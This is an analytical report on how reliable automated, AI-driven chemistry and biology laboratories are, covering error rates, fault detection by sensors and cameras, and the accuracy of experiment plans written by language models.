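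Now suppose that 1% of tests fail on average. If the failures are independent, almost every full batch contains about 61 failures, and a clean batch practically never happens. If the failures all come from missing enzyme, 99 batches in 100 are perfect and the other is a total loss. For the same average error rate, shared causes can make clean runs more common than the formula predicts, but they also make the bad runs much worse.

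Shared causes also weaken detection and recovery. Duplicate samples made from the same faulty mixture will give matching results, so comparing them won't reveal the fault. A robot that retries a failed step with the same reagent will probably fail again. An engineer who measures detection (d) and recovery (r) only on isolated faults, such as dropped vials, will overestimate how well the system handles faults with a shared cause.

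### What a run of 11,382 operations can prove

AutoDNA is a system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which language-model agents plan and run DNA experiments. Its developers report that it stored data in DNA and read the data back without error in a process of 11,382 instrument operations (中村, 2026, *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか*). Even if only one operation in 10,000 went wrong without recovery, a run of this length would succeed only about 32% of the time, assuming errors are independent.

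The successful run shows that the error rate is low, but not exactly how low. The usual way to set an upper limit is to find the rate at which a run with no unrecovered errors would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)¹¹³⁸² = 0.05 gives an upper limit of about 0.026% with 95% confidence. At that rate, a second run of the same length would fail about 19 times in 20, so a single success is compatible both with a system that nearly always works and with one that usually fails.

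Only the number of runs matters for predicting whether the next identical run will succeed, so the large number of operations doesn't help. After k clean runs in a row, the lower limit on the success rate at 95% confidence is 0.05 to the power 1/k, which is 37% after three runs and 74% after ten. It takes 59 consecutive clean runs to show, with the same confidence, that at least 95% of runs will succeed.

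The limit of 0.026% is also somewhat optimistic. It assumes that correct data mean no unrecovered error occurred, although some errors may have left the data intact. It also assumes that the operations were independent, but many may have used the same reagent lots and calibration. If so, the 11,382 operations amount to only one test of those shared conditions.

Finally, the calculation assumes that the developers would have reported the run whatever its outcome. A team whose system succeeds 32% of the time has a 69% chance of at least one clean run in three attempts. If it publishes only that run, readers will think the system is far more reliable than it is. Nothing suggests that AutoDNA's developers did this, but readers cannot rule it out without knowing the number of attempts. The Argonne group described its 387-command run as its best, so the same calculation for that run would give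 too favourable a limit.

### What researchers are asked to report, and what they do report

Volk and Abolhasani proposed seven measures for self-driving laboratories: degree of autonomy, operational lifetime, throughput, experimental precision, material usage, the range of experiments the system can reach, and the efficiency of its search. They recommend reporting both demonstrated and theoretical values for lifetime and throughput. One of their systems could take 1,200 measurements an hour at full speed but took about 100 when the reactions were slow.

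Readers can check most of these quantities, unlike general claims of high performance. But the seven do not include per-step error rate, run completion or interventions. In 2026 Salazar-Villacis and Benyahia asked for several of the missing figures. They want studies to report at least per-step error rates, variation within and between runs, how the system failed and whether it recovered. They also want complete records of data and protocols, so that other laboratories can repeat the work. Chen and colleagues would add tests of how well a system handles drift and how often it violates its constraints.

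Practice was well behind even the first of these proposals when Volk and Abolhasani examined 17 studies. Of these, 71% gave no data on the precision of the experimental system, the most basic evidence of repeatability, and 65% included no comparison of algorithms. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covered 111 studies found by searching for "self-driving lab", and only 40% of them reported a direct effort to benchmark performance. Neither survey counted how many studies give per-step error rates. For most published systems, then, readers don't have a trustworthy value of p to use in the formula.

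### Acceleration factors

The measure researchers quote most readily is the acceleration factor, which describes speed. It is the number of experiments a reference strategy needs to reach a target result, divided by the number the laboratory's algorithm needs. The reference strategy is often to choose recipes at random. If 1% of all recipes meet the target, each random pick has a 0.99 probability of missing, so it takes 69 picks to have an even chance of at least one hit (0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5). An algorithm that reaches the target in 12 experiments has an acceleration factor of 69/12, or just under 6.

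Adesiji and colleagues found that the median published factor was also six, with a range from 1.3 to 100. Only seven of the 33 factors in their table come from physical experiments in which researchers ran both strategies. Nineteen come from replaying an algorithm on a table of completed experiments, and seven from computer models. Replays are cheap, and the best result is known in advance, but they leave out physical failures such as a robot dropping a vial.

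The factor depends heavily on the target. In a study covered by the survey, Gongora and colleagues used an algorithm to design tough mechanical structures and compared it with a grid of 600 designs, each tested three times. The algorithm was 18 times faster at matching the grid's best result. With the algorithm's own best result as the target, the factor was 56. The structures it found were only modestly better, however. According to the survey, the enhancement factor, which is the algorithm's best result divided by the reference's best after the same number of experiments, was about 1.2.

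An algorithm's speedup also depends on the baseline, so a factor measured against random choice doesn't show how much time a laboratory would save compared with its own chemists. In a simple simulated search for the best synthesis temperature, people needed 13 or 14 trials and the algorithm needed ten, a factor of 1.3. Shields and colleagues used existing reaction data to compare an algorithm with 50 expert chemists on a problem with ten dimensions. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but the algorithm had overtaken them on average by the fifteenth.

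None of this measures reliability. Suppose the algorithm needs 20 valid experiments and random choice needs 120, but a faulty gripper ruins a third of all samples. The totals rise to about 30 and 180, and the acceleration factor is still 6. Some errors even raise the factor, because the algorithm appears to succeed early if an instrument records a falsely high value that passes the target.

Random noise slows the search. In simulations by Adesiji and colleagues, noise sharply increased the number of experiments needed when results changed abruptly from one recipe to the next. Volk and Abolhasani also found that noise made their simulated search less effective, and they argue that running experiments faster often can't make up for imprecision. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* also distinguishes speed from reliability in its account of A-Lab, whose paper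 on dozens of rapidly made new materials later needed a correction.

Selective publication can inflate acceleration factors just as it inflates run lengths. All 33 factors in the survey are above 1. The algorithms may in fact beat their references, but a group whose algorithm lost to random choice would also have had little reason to publish the comparison. The seven physical comparisons have a median factor of 18, compared with 5 for the replays. Seven values are too few to explain the gap, but researchers may be more likely to publish an expensive comparison when the result is impressive. Groups could remove much of this doubt by fixing the target and the reference strategy before they start and publishing every run they attempt, including those that stopped halfway.

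## What fails in the physical work, and how much of it is detected?

Whether a machine detects a fault depends on what went wrong and which sensors it has. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) distinguishes explicit failures, in which a device reports an error or stops responding, from implicit failures, which are silent. A jammed plate washer displays an error code, which staff look up in the manual, but an instrument whose calibration has lapsed keeps producing plausible numbers.

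Some machines report success after failing. *Towards a Modular Architecture for Science Factories* (2023) gives the example of a misaligned robot arm that drops a sample during a transfer and reports the transfer as complete. Software that reads only the robot's reports can't detect this, so the laboratory needs a camera or other separate sensor.

| Fault | Does the machine notice? | Effect if nobody notices |
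|---|---|---|
| Missing pipette tip | Usually, if it has a tip sensor | The well receives no liquid |
| Air bubble or foam in the tip | Often, if it monitors pressure | The well receives too little liquid |
| Partial dispense | Often, if it monitors pressure | The well receives too little, and a reused tip may carry the rest to the next well |
| Dropped vessel | Only if a sensor or camera checks the transfer | Later steps act on an empty position |
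| Misplaced vessel | Only if a camera checks the layout, or the robot hits something | Results go under the wrong recipe |
| Blocked tip or tubing | Often, if it monitors pressure | A good recipe looks like a failed reaction |
| Lost communication | Usually, because a command times out | Software may match a late reply to the wrong sample |
| Calibration drift | Rarely, without reference samples | All results shift gradually |

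Lost communication usually stops a run, so it threatens the data less than the other failures do, but there are exceptions. In *La Agente Óptima*, Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026) connected a language-model agent to two robotic platforms. One platform exchanged requests and results over shared channels without identifying numbers, so a result could have been matched to the wrong experiment. The team avoided this by running one experiment at a time.

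### One short dispense

Suppose a laboratory's best yield so far is 70%, and its surrogate model predicts 68% for an untried recipe, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The recipe would yield 74% if followed correctly. It calls for 0.5 millilitres of catalyst solution, but half of the liquid stays in the pipette tip, which reduces the yield to 55%. Because the robot completed every command, the software records a 55% yield with 0.5 millilitres of catalyst solution.

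The record looks normal, because the result is 1.3 standard deviations from the prediction and a miss at least that large happens about one time in five. The model then lowers its predictions for similar recipes. For a recipe that also started at 68% and has a correlation of 0.9 with this one, the predicted yield falls to about 56% and the expected improvement to practically zero. If the tip had emptied properly, the prediction would have risen to 73%, with an expected improvement of about 1.5 points over the new best of 74%. The laboratory therefore abandons the most promising region it has found, and a chemist who reads the data later will conclude that this amount of catalyst works badly. Measuring the same sample again would give 55% again, so the laboratory would have to make the recipe a second time to find the error.

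*AI for Science in Space* (2026) recommends that laboratories record a failed transfer or a blocked line separately from a valid experiment with a disappointing result. The two can be hard to tell apart. In a flow-chemistry campaign by Möller and colleagues, the first experiment returned a yield of exactly zero, and the instrument's software marked the analysis as valid. Either no product had formed or the software had missed its signal. When the operator asked the agent to investigate, it retrieved the raw spectrum and found a strong signal from another compound but none where the product's should have been. The measurement had therefore worked and the zero was probably real, but the spectrum could not show whether every reagent had reached the reactor in the right amount.

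The agent also set up a program to stop the campaign after five zero or missing results in a row, since such a streak suggests a broken instrument. The rule is sensible, but the campaign had only 23 experiments, so a fault could have used up more than a fifth of them before the program stopped it. The rule also would not detect a single dispense that delivered too little material and only lowered the yield.

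### Pressure sensors

A technician who pipettes by hand can see whether the tip has filled. Expensive liquid handlers check this by measuring pressure. Hamilton, which makes these machines, places a sensor in the air space between the piston and the liquid. As the piston draws back, the pressure drops and liquid enters the tip. The pressure then settles slightly below atmospheric, which holds the liquid in place.

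Each common fault changes this curve in its own way. A clot blocks the opening, so the pressure falls much further than usual. If the vessel runs out of liquid, the pressure ends up too high. Foam makes the curve jagged. Engineers record the normal curve for a given liquid and volume, then set limits around it. When a reading crosses a limit, the machine can react or merely log the error. If it only logs the error, the fault stays hidden until someone reads the log.

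Tecan, another manufacturer, sells pressure monitoring as an add-on for one of its older lines, according to the company's *Troubleshooting Pressure Monitored Pipetting (PMP) errors*. Tecan also has a method that uses the liquid level to detect clots. The software calculates where the surface should be after the tip has drawn its volume, and compares this with the height at which the tip leaves the liquid. A clot hanging from the tip delays the exit, and the mismatch triggers an error message.

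Neither method can detect a pipette that draws up the right volume of the wrong reagent, provided that the two liquids flow alike.

The Opentrons OT-2 is the most widely used open-source liquid handler in academic self-driving laboratories, according to Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*. It has no pressure monitoring, cannot detect liquid levels, and reports only the errors that its Python code raises. Machines with full pressure monitoring cost roughly $100,000 to $300,000, according to the same paper.

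The newer Opentrons Flex has more sensors, but they can still miss some failures. Opentrons' *Pipettes* explains that pressure sensors detect the liquid's surface as the tip approaches it, which is more limited than monitoring the pressure while the liquid moves. The eight-channel and 96-channel pipettes each have these sensors on only two channels. A single optical switch checks for tips by detecting the position of the ejector that all the channels share, so it may well not detect that one of eight tips is missing.

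Even a properly working pipette has some error. Opentrons specifies that its small single-channel pipette may be off by up to 8% on average when delivering 1 microlitre from a 50-microlitre tip, with a further random spread of 7%. For its larger pipette delivering 1,000 microlitres, the figures are 0.5% and 0.15%. A laboratory that works with very small volumes therefore can't treat every shortfall of a few per cent as a fault.

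### Cameras that check the layout

Many errors happen before the robot moves, when a person puts a plate or a rack in the wrong place. Tecan's DeckCheck photographs the loaded worktable and compares it with a stored image. Qiu, Kamrany and colleagues (2026) report in *A Passive AI System for Verifying Physical State on Automated Liquid Handlers* that Tecan's manual lists several differences DeckCheck can't flag, including the wrong type of tip and a plate turned by 180 degrees. The turned plate is particularly bad because every well still receives liquid, but each result goes under another sample's name. The first sample, for example, is where the software expects the last one.

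Qiu and colleagues built a cheaper checker for the Flex from a webcam and image-recognition software that identifies the object in each position. Its identifications agreed with the protocol 95.1% of the time on a correctly loaded robot, and 97.73% of the time in a second test with three camera positions and two kinds of lighting. Nearly all the errors in the second test came from two combinations of camera position and lighting. In one of them, the software mistook the same metal block for a tube rack in all 25 images, so taking more pictures from the same spot would not have corrected the error.

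Nearly every error fell in a different image, so almost a third of the 154 images contained at least one false mismatch. These tests provide little evidence of how many real mistakes the checker would catch, because the decks were loaded correctly. Qiu and colleagues list recording real setup mistakes as future work. The checker also can't stop the robot, measure volumes or detect a single missing tip.

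### AEGIS: checking the code

Setty and colleagues built AEGIS to add two kinds of checking to the OT-2 robot. The first checks the protocol before the run for steps that the robot can execute but that would spoil the experiment. For example, PCR, a method that copies DNA, needs a control well with no DNA. If the robot uses the same tip for a DNA sample and then for the control, the control can give a false positive even though the code runs without an error.

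The team wrote 22 rules of this kind, such as requiring a fresh tip before the control. A language model receives the rules, a guide to the robot's commands and the protocol, and reports which rules the protocol breaks. The test set had 24 protocols for five types of laboratory work. The team planted one error in each of 13 and took the other 11, which were supposed to be correct, mainly from Opentrons' tutorials and protocol library. Two of those tutorials reused a tip unsafely, so the adjusted scores count 15 faulty protocols.

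To summarise the results, the team used F1, a score that combines two measures. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of faults that raise an alarm. If a system catches C faults, misses M and raises A false alarms, then

F1 = 2C/(2C + M + A)

The best versions of the checker caught all 15 faults and raised one false alarm, for an F1 score of 0.97. Without the adjustment, the score would be 0.90 because the two tutorials would also count as false alarms.

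All five language models tested caught every planted fault. With the rules, each raised one to three false alarms. Without them, most raised six to eight, and GPT-4o flagged 10 of the 11 supposedly correct protocols. A program that applied the rules by matching patterns in the code, without a language model, missed five faults, mostly because finding them required following the code through loops and functions. A free model, Nemotron-3 Ultra, did as well as the best of the paid models, though it took about a minute per protocol.

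This is good evidence that the checker can apply rules it has been given. But every planted error broke one of the 22 rules, so the test does not measure how well the checker finds mistakes that no rule covers. The checker caught all 15 errors, but its true detection rate for similar errors could still be as low as about 82%, by the same calculation as for AutoDNA's single long run.

### AEGIS: watching the pipette

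The second part of AEGIS monitors the pipette with a webcam. The webcam takes four images of the tip for each well: as the tip draws up liquid, as it travels, as it dispenses and afterwards. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, finds 15 patterns that can be combined to reproduce the images from normal wells. If the patterns reproduce a new well's images poorly, something unusual has probably happened, and the well gets a high anomaly score.

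The team first tested this score by itself on recorded images from the large (1,000-microlitre) pipette. The monitor flagged 23 of the 36 wells with planted faults (64%) and six of the ten normal wells (60%), so at this setting an alarm gave almost no information about whether a well was faulty. The F1 was still 0.71 because most of the test wells were faulty. A monitor that flagged all 46 wells would have scored 0.88.

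The scores are more useful than this threshold suggests, because a faulty well scored higher than a normal one about 80% of the time. Setty and colleagues explain that a threshold set on one plate does not transfer perfectly to another, since lighting and camera position change. Ten normal wells are also too few to measure the false-alarm rate accurately.

The monitor caught large faults more often than small ones. It found all three cases in which three-quarters of the liquid stayed in the tip, but only one of three in which a quarter stayed. It caught five of six complete failures to dispense and one of six air bubbles. On the small, 20-microlitre pipette, F1 fell to 0.47 and recall to 31% because the tip covers too few pixels in the image. Adding training images did not help.

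In live use, the anomaly score can't stop the robot. It selects unusual wells, about 16% of the total, and sends their images to Claude Opus 4.7, which decides whether to pause the run. This default mode costs an estimated $1.63 for a 96-well plate. Sending every well to the language model costs $10.33. The team planted one fault per run and made five runs for each condition:

| Planted fault | Liquid | Caught in default mode | Caught when the language model sees every well |
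|---|---|---|---|
| Missing tip | Red dye | 5 of 5 | Not tested separately |
| Partial dispense | Red dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Partial dispense | Yellow dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Partial dispense | Water | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| No liquid drawn up | Red dye | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The water result matters most for biology, where many reagents are colourless. A clear liquid in a clear tip is barely visible to a side-on camera, and Setty and colleagues propose photographing the plate from above after the run. They report that the anomaly score caught eight of 12 water faults in the recorded images, the same number as for red dye, and conclude that the later stages of the live system lost the signal. But the score also flagged normal wells so often that catching eight of 12 is weak evidence that it can detect water faults.

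After a failed dispense, the robot took 13.27 seconds on average to halt. Collecting the images took about 4 seconds, and the language model's decision took another 5.5. The robot then finished its current step before it paused. In these tests it discarded the tip after every well, so it stopped before it could contaminate the next one. In a protocol that uses the same tip for several wells, the robot could reach the next well before it halted.

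### What five trials establish

The monitor caught all 5 missing tips, but with so few trials its true detection rate could be much lower. Setty and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 100%, using the Wilson method, which works better than the usual formula for small samples. A monitor that caught only 57% of missing tips would still catch five in a row about 6% of the time (0.57⁵ ≈ 0.06).

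The interval for 3 out of 5 runs from 23% to 88%, and the interval for 0 out of 5 runs from 0% to 43%. The intervals for 3 out of 5 and 5 out of 5 overlap so much that the apparent benefit of showing every well to the language model could be chance, although it appeared with both dyes. The way the image software works is a better reason to trust the missing-tip result than the five trials are. When a tip is missing, the software finds no tip to outline, which is a much clearer signal than a little leftover liquid.

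All of these were planted faults on one robot. Natural faults may look different, and none of the figures shows how often they occur.

### LabRobFail: failures in simulation

In *LabRobFail*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) generated laboratory accidents in a physics simulator because recording thousands of real ones would be slow and dangerous. Their software creates failures in three ways. It shifts the robot's target positions or makes the gripper malfunction, it changes physical properties such as friction and viscosity, and it skips steps, reverses them or substitutes the wrong object. The dataset has more than 20,000 recordings of successful and failed attempts in over 70 task scenarios, with 11 types of failure grouped under perception, grasping, motion, logic and safety.

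In the benchmark, a model receives a series of images and must judge whether something went wrong, find the frame where it happened, classify the failure, rate its severity and propose a correction. The team also trained its own model, starting from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. In the table, "familiar" scenes resemble the training data, and the last column covers scenes with both new objects and new surroundings.

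| Task | Best general-purpose model, familiar scenes | LabRobFail's model, familiar scenes | LabRobFail's model, new scenes and objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a failure | 59.5% | 90.8% | 71.0% |
| Find the frame | 15.9% | 77.2% | 41.4% |
| Classify the failure | 42.1% | 73.2% | 48.7% |
| Propose a correction (text overlap, 0 to 1) | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.39 |

The general-purpose models did little better than guessing at detection, which is a yes-or-no question; GPT-5.4 scored 52.3%. The specialised model led the untrained Qwen3-VL by 31 points in familiar scenes, but by only 8 when both the objects and the surroundings were new. The correction scores need particular caution because they measure how closely the wording matches a reference answer, and the reference answers came from templates that the specialised model had also learned from.

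A more direct test is whether the advice helps a robot finish its task. Wang and colleagues had the model supervise two robot-control programs in eight combinations of program and task, with 25 attempts each. Success rates rose in all eight combinations, by 4 to 16 percentage points, or one to four extra successes in 25 attempts. The largest gain was in pouring, from 32% to 48%. In four of the eight combinations, the robot still failed more than half the time.

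These recoveries also took place in simulation. *AI for Science in Space* points out that for a recovery to be useful, the robot must resume its movement and it must still be possible to tell which sample is which, whether it is contaminated and whether later measurements are valid. If a robot picks up a dropped vial and carries on, an obvious failure may become an undetected one. People can also recover from faults by steering the robot remotely. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues, 2026) tried this on staged faults such as a dropped vial.

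### Records from working laboratories

Planted and simulated faults show what a detector can catch, but only records from ordinary use can show which faults happen and how often. Few such records are public. *Automating Care by Self-maintainability for Full Laboratory Automation* describes people still dealing with pipetting errors and bubbles around automated equipment, but gives no counts.

The flow-chemistry campaign by Möller and colleagues lasted 128 hours. The equipment was in use for 34 hours and idle for 94, mostly because of nights and a 45-hour stop to prepare hardware. The idle hours don't measure breakdowns, since nobody had planned to run the equipment through every night. The operator sent the agent 69 messages over 23 experiments, an average of three per experiment. This is a useful measure of the operator's attention, but it isn't a count of interventions because the messages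 include questions and changes of goal.

A robotics project outside the laboratory shows how failures could be recorded better. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports on 96 robots that made 9,834 attempts at their tasks. Its log separates failed attempts from system errors and gives the time, type and affected robot for each of 30 fault incidents. These incidents affected 22 robots and occurred about once per 330 attempts. Some robots succeeded in most attempts and others failed in most, which an average for the whole fleet would hide.

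*Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) proposes that laboratories report results separately for each task, device and type of fault, along with the resources used by retries and the worst outcomes. The breakdown by fault type is especially important because a detector's overall detection rate depends on the mix of faults it meets. In the recorded tests, AEGIS caught 83% of complete failures to dispense and 17% of air bubbles. If four faults in five were failures to dispense and the rest were bubbles, it would catch 70% of all faults, but only 30% if the proportions were reversed. No published log shows which mix is closer to a typical OT-2's, so nobody can yet put a reliable detection rate into the formula for a clean run.

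## How often do language models plan experiments wrongly?

A robot can make every movement correctly and still ruin an experiment if the plan is bad. When a language model writes the plan, the chance of a bad one depends on the model, how clearly the chemist worded the request, and what checks follow. The figures below come from tests that differ considerably in what they count as an error.

### Four kinds of bad plan

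Code that will not run does the least harm, because the lab loses time but no samples. AutoLabs, a system from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), turns a chemist's request into an instruction file for a large liquid handler called Big Kahuna. Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2026) report in *AutoLabs* that they had occasional trouble loading the files for their most complicated experiment.

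Code can also run but carry out the wrong experiment. The same complicated request called for six reaction times, from 15 to 150 minutes. AutoLabs planned a timer for each vial, then inserted a stray delay that made the timers ineffective. An engineer had the delay removed. Otherwise, the robot would presumably have recorded the wrong reaction times.

A plan can have the right steps but the wrong quantities. In another test, the chemist wanted battery electrolytes containing up to 1% ethylene carbonate, which the robot would dispense as a 1% solution. Some versions of AutoLabs treated this solution as pure ethylene carbonate. For a 500-microlitre sample at 0.4%, the robot needs 200 microlitres of the solution. Treating the solution as pure reduces that to 2 microlitres, so the sample gets a hundredth of the intended ethylene carbonate.

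A procedure can also be correct but unsafe. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes students in a ventilated room heating ethanol and toluene in open containers on non-sparking hot plates. The solutions may well reach the right temperature, but flammable vapour still escapes near the workstations, where it can ignite or harm anyone who breathes it.

### From Coscientist and ChemCrow to AutoLabs

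Coscientist and ChemCrow, both from 2023, were early demonstrations that a language model could plan chemistry using tools. Coscientist, the GPT-4 agent from Carnegie Mellon, broke each synthesis goal into steps and looked up the hardware documentation it needed. *Nature* published the Coscientist paper in December 2023 (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *Inside AutoLabs*). ChemCrow combined a language model with software for looking up information and doing calculations.

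Developers have since gained access to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. AutoLabs also leaves less to the language model, which writes a simple list of steps that ordinary code translates into the long file Big Kahuna needs. Testing has changed as well. Panapitiya and colleagues criticise the habit of reporting only whether an agent completed its whole task, because this hides where its plans go wrong.

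In AutoLabs, a supervisor agent talks to the user and passes tasks to five other agents, which clarify the request, calculate amounts, assign chemicals to vials, add operations such as heating and stirring, and put the steps in order. Another agent checks the result. According to Rock-Torcivia, the team began with a single agent but found that it lost track of its instructions as conversations grew longer.

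The calculating agent can call four small programs. They do the arithmetic reliably, but they get the density of each chemical from a language model, so they can still return a wrong volume. The agent can also enter the wrong input. In one experiment, it entered "ammonia" instead of "28% ammonia", and the program returned the wrong concentration.

### A thousand test procedures

The team wrote reference procedures for five experiments of increasing difficulty:

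| Experiment | Steps in the reference | Furthest test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Naphthalene calibration samples | 6 | Run on the robot |
| 2. Battery electrolytes | 11 | Run on the robot |
| 3. Synthesis on one plate | 17 | Simulation |
| 4. Synthesis, then dilution on a second plate | 21 | Simulation |
| 5. Timed synthesis on several plates | 15 | Simulation |

It then compared 20 configurations of AutoLabs. They differed in whether one agent or several did the work, whether the agents used GPT-4o or the reasoning model o3-mini, whether they had the calculation programs, and how the system checked itself. Each configuration attempted each experiment ten times, producing about 1,000 procedures. Whenever an agent asked a question, a script told it to use its best judgement.

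The plans were scored in two ways. F1, which AEGIS's developers also used, combines precision and recall to compare the planned steps with those in the reference, but it ignores the amounts. The amount error is the root-mean-square difference between the planned and correct amounts in each vial, divided by the gap between the largest and smallest correct amounts. The table averages over the tool and self-check settings. The two approximate values are calculated from percentage improvements that Panapitiya and colleagues report.

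| Configuration | F1 for steps | Amount error |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with GPT-4o | 0.79 | About 0.16 |
| One agent with o3-mini | 0.81 | About 0.04 |
| Several agents, one of them with o3-mini | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Several agents, all with o3-mini | 0.80 | 0.03 |

Using the reasoning model reduced errors in the amounts by far the most. Panapitiya and colleagues' percentages imply that several GPT-4o agents had roughly the same error in amounts as one GPT-4o agent. The fall in error from the first row to the last is therefore better evidence for changing the model, although they present it as evidence that sophisticated multi-agent designs are necessary.

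The F1 scores understate how well the all-reasoning version performed. It often split one addition of water into several, which wastes time but leaves the right mixture in the vial. The published reference is also only one of several valid procedures. In Experiment 3, AutoLabs tended to add water and ammonia last instead of first, and the team judged both orders scientifically valid.

The amount error has the opposite weakness, because it can stay low when a plan gets a minor ingredient badly wrong. Each sample in Experiment 1 contains between 5 and 50 milligrams of naphthalene in about 10,000 microlitres of methanol. If a plan put a tenth of the correct amount of naphthalene in every vial, the samples would be useless for calibration. But the amount error would be only about 0.002, far better than the best average in the table, because the score pools milligrams and microlitres and divides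 by a range of nearly 10,000. F1 would be perfect, since every step is present.

The main result in the abstract of *AutoLabs* is an F1 above 0.89 on difficult syntheses using more than one plate. Panapitiya and colleagues called this "near-expert" accuracy in their 2025 preprint, but in the journal version they claim only that AutoLabs approaches the expert's reference procedures. A plan for the 21-step synthesis with 19 correct steps, two missing and two unnecessary would score 0.90, and whether it is usable depends on which two steps are missing.

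### When a model checks its own plan

AutoLabs can check a plan in two ways before the user sees it. In a guided check, the model goes through seven topics one at a time, including units, delays, plates and transfers. In an unguided check, o3-mini reviews the whole plan for any mistake and can revise it up to five times.

Guided checks improved the steps, while unguided checks improved the amounts, cutting the amount error by 37% for a single agent using GPT-4o and by more than half in every other group. Some of that gain probably came from the model rather than the style of checking, because the unguided check always used o3-mini, even when the planning agents used GPT-4o. Unguided checks also lowered F1 by adding more of those superfluous water steps.

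A self-check works best on errors that are visible in the plan, such as a solid measured in microlitres or a heating step with no duration. A misread request is harder to catch this way. If a model has mistaken a 1% solution for a pure chemical, it may well make the same mistake when it rereads the request, and every later calculation will then be consistent with that mistake. A stronger model can catch this kind of error.

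When a model lacks information it needs, asking the user helps more than another review, because rereading cannot supply what is missing. The description of Experiment 4 included cooling the plate to 25°C after heating, and AutoLabs's plans almost always included the step. Where a description left out a necessary cooling step, about half of the plans did too. Panapitiya and colleagues traced other omissions to instructions that did not give the robot's normal ranges for settings such as shaking speed.

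Repeating a check therefore has limits. If each review has an independent 50% chance of catching any given error, five reviews would leave about 3% of the errors. But if the model always recognises the same half of the errors and never recognises the rest, 50% remain however many reviews it does. Rock-Torcivia quotes Panapitiya as saying that the process can repeat until the system "is confident" that no errors remain. In the second case, the system would reach that point after one review, with half of the errors still present.

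In *BioMARS 2.0* (2026), a system for planning and running biological experiments, language models write the protocol and a program with deterministic rules checks it for consistency. Such a program does not repeat the models' misreadings, but like AEGIS's rule-based check of robot code, it can find only the mistakes its designers anticipated.

People and the self-checks caught different errors. One systems engineer who knew Big Kahuna well improved most of the plans by correcting calculations and concepts, but overlooked a missing stirring speed in Experiment 3 and caps assigned to the wrong plate in Experiment 4. Three data scientists and software engineers without chemical expertise also tried the system, with instructions to answer its questions but not to correct it. On the simple and moderately difficult experiments, their plans were less accurate than those AutoLabs made when the scripted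 instructions were to use its own judgement, apparently because some of the users' answers were ambiguous.

### Retrieval helped one version and hurt another

In retrieval, software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's instructions. The AutoLabs team supplied procedures from three similar past experiments and tested two versions of the system, both of which used the reasoning model in only one agent. Average F1 rose by 0.044 in the version without tools or self-checks, but fell by 0.024 in the version with both, where the amount error also rose by 0.028. The preprint emphasized the gains, reporting improvements of 4% to 12% on Experiments 2 to 5.

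Panapitiya and colleagues suggest that retrieved text can bring in irrelevant or conflicting instructions. A past procedure is a good source for how to set timers, and the timed experiment benefited in both versions. But the procedure also contains amounts and conditions that were right only for the earlier experiment. Zhou and colleagues found a similar problem with safety questions. When they added passages from authoritative safety documents, most models became less accurate, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.

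### Only two experiments reached the robot

The robot fully carried out only Experiments 1 and 2. The procedures the engineer helped correct all loaded, and all five ran in a simulation that does not move the arms. The simulation checks only whether the instructions are valid for the robot, so a plan with a hundredth of the intended ethylene carbonate would also pass.

According to PNNL's announcement, *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (PNNL, 2026), Panapitiya said that AutoLabs successfully translated the experiments "in every instance". That is roughly true if success means producing steps for the robot, but the AutoLabs paper's scores show that many of the unaided plans contained errors. Only the two easiest of the five experiments were physically run, both on the same instrument in one laboratory.

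### Protocol tests from 2026

GPT-4o and o3-mini are old models by late-2026 standards, so AutoLabs's scores probably understate what current models can do. A more recent test comes from Benchling, a laboratory software company. In *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar and Singhal (2026) collected 149 changes that scientists had made to published biology protocols during real work. They gave nine language models the same tasks and marked the answers against weighted lists of what a correct change must include.

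In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2%, and the other eight models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. Even the best of ten attempts was imperfect, and a laboratory would not know which attempt was the best. Adapting a protocol is hard because one change can require others, such as a larger tube and a longer heating time when a sample's volume is doubled.

The 59.2% is the share of marks earned, not the share of protocols that would have worked. An answer could earn most of the marks and still omit the one change the experiment depends on. It could also lose marks for leaving out a detail that any technician would supply.

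BioMARS 2.0's developers had four models write protocols for 47 tasks, with each model using two methods per task, which gave 376 protocols. They used a different scoring system, which gives each protocol up to 30 points for staying within the task, 30 for accurate content, 20 for experimental logic and 20 for structure and detail. A protocol could therefore score 70 or more even if it specified a concentration that would ruin the experiment.

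The choice of tasks matters as much as the marking. *K-Bench* (2026), a test based on what users ask a scientific agent to do, distinguishes between tasks taken from practice and tasks that researchers invent for measurement. *LabCompiler* (2026) uses both kinds. One set has 2,000 biological protocols with one planted error each, in four equal groups. The other comes from student teams in the iGEM synthetic-biology competition and has real errors that experts found and corrected. Planted errors are easy to mark because the answer is known. But, as with AEGIS's detection rates, the overall score depends on the mix of errors, which in this case the designers chose.

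### LabSafety Bench: hazards and consequences

LabSafety Bench, published as a preprint in 2024 and later in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, tests whether models recognise dangers in biology, chemistry and physics laboratories. It has 765 multiple-choice questions, 133 of them with images, and 404 written scenarios. Open questions about the scenarios ask the model either to list hazards or to say what would follow from a particular unsafe action.

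GPT-4o drafted many of the questions and scenarios, and human experts checked them. For the open questions, o3-mini decides whether an answer covers each point in the reference, and the score is the share of points covered. Zhou and colleagues reviewed more than 200 of these decisions and found no mistakes.

They tested 19 models, of which the newest, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, came out in early 2025:

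| Task | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, text only | GPT-4o | 86.6% |
| Multiple choice with an image | GPT-4o | 85.0% |
| List the hazards in a scenario | GPT-4o-mini | 67.9% |
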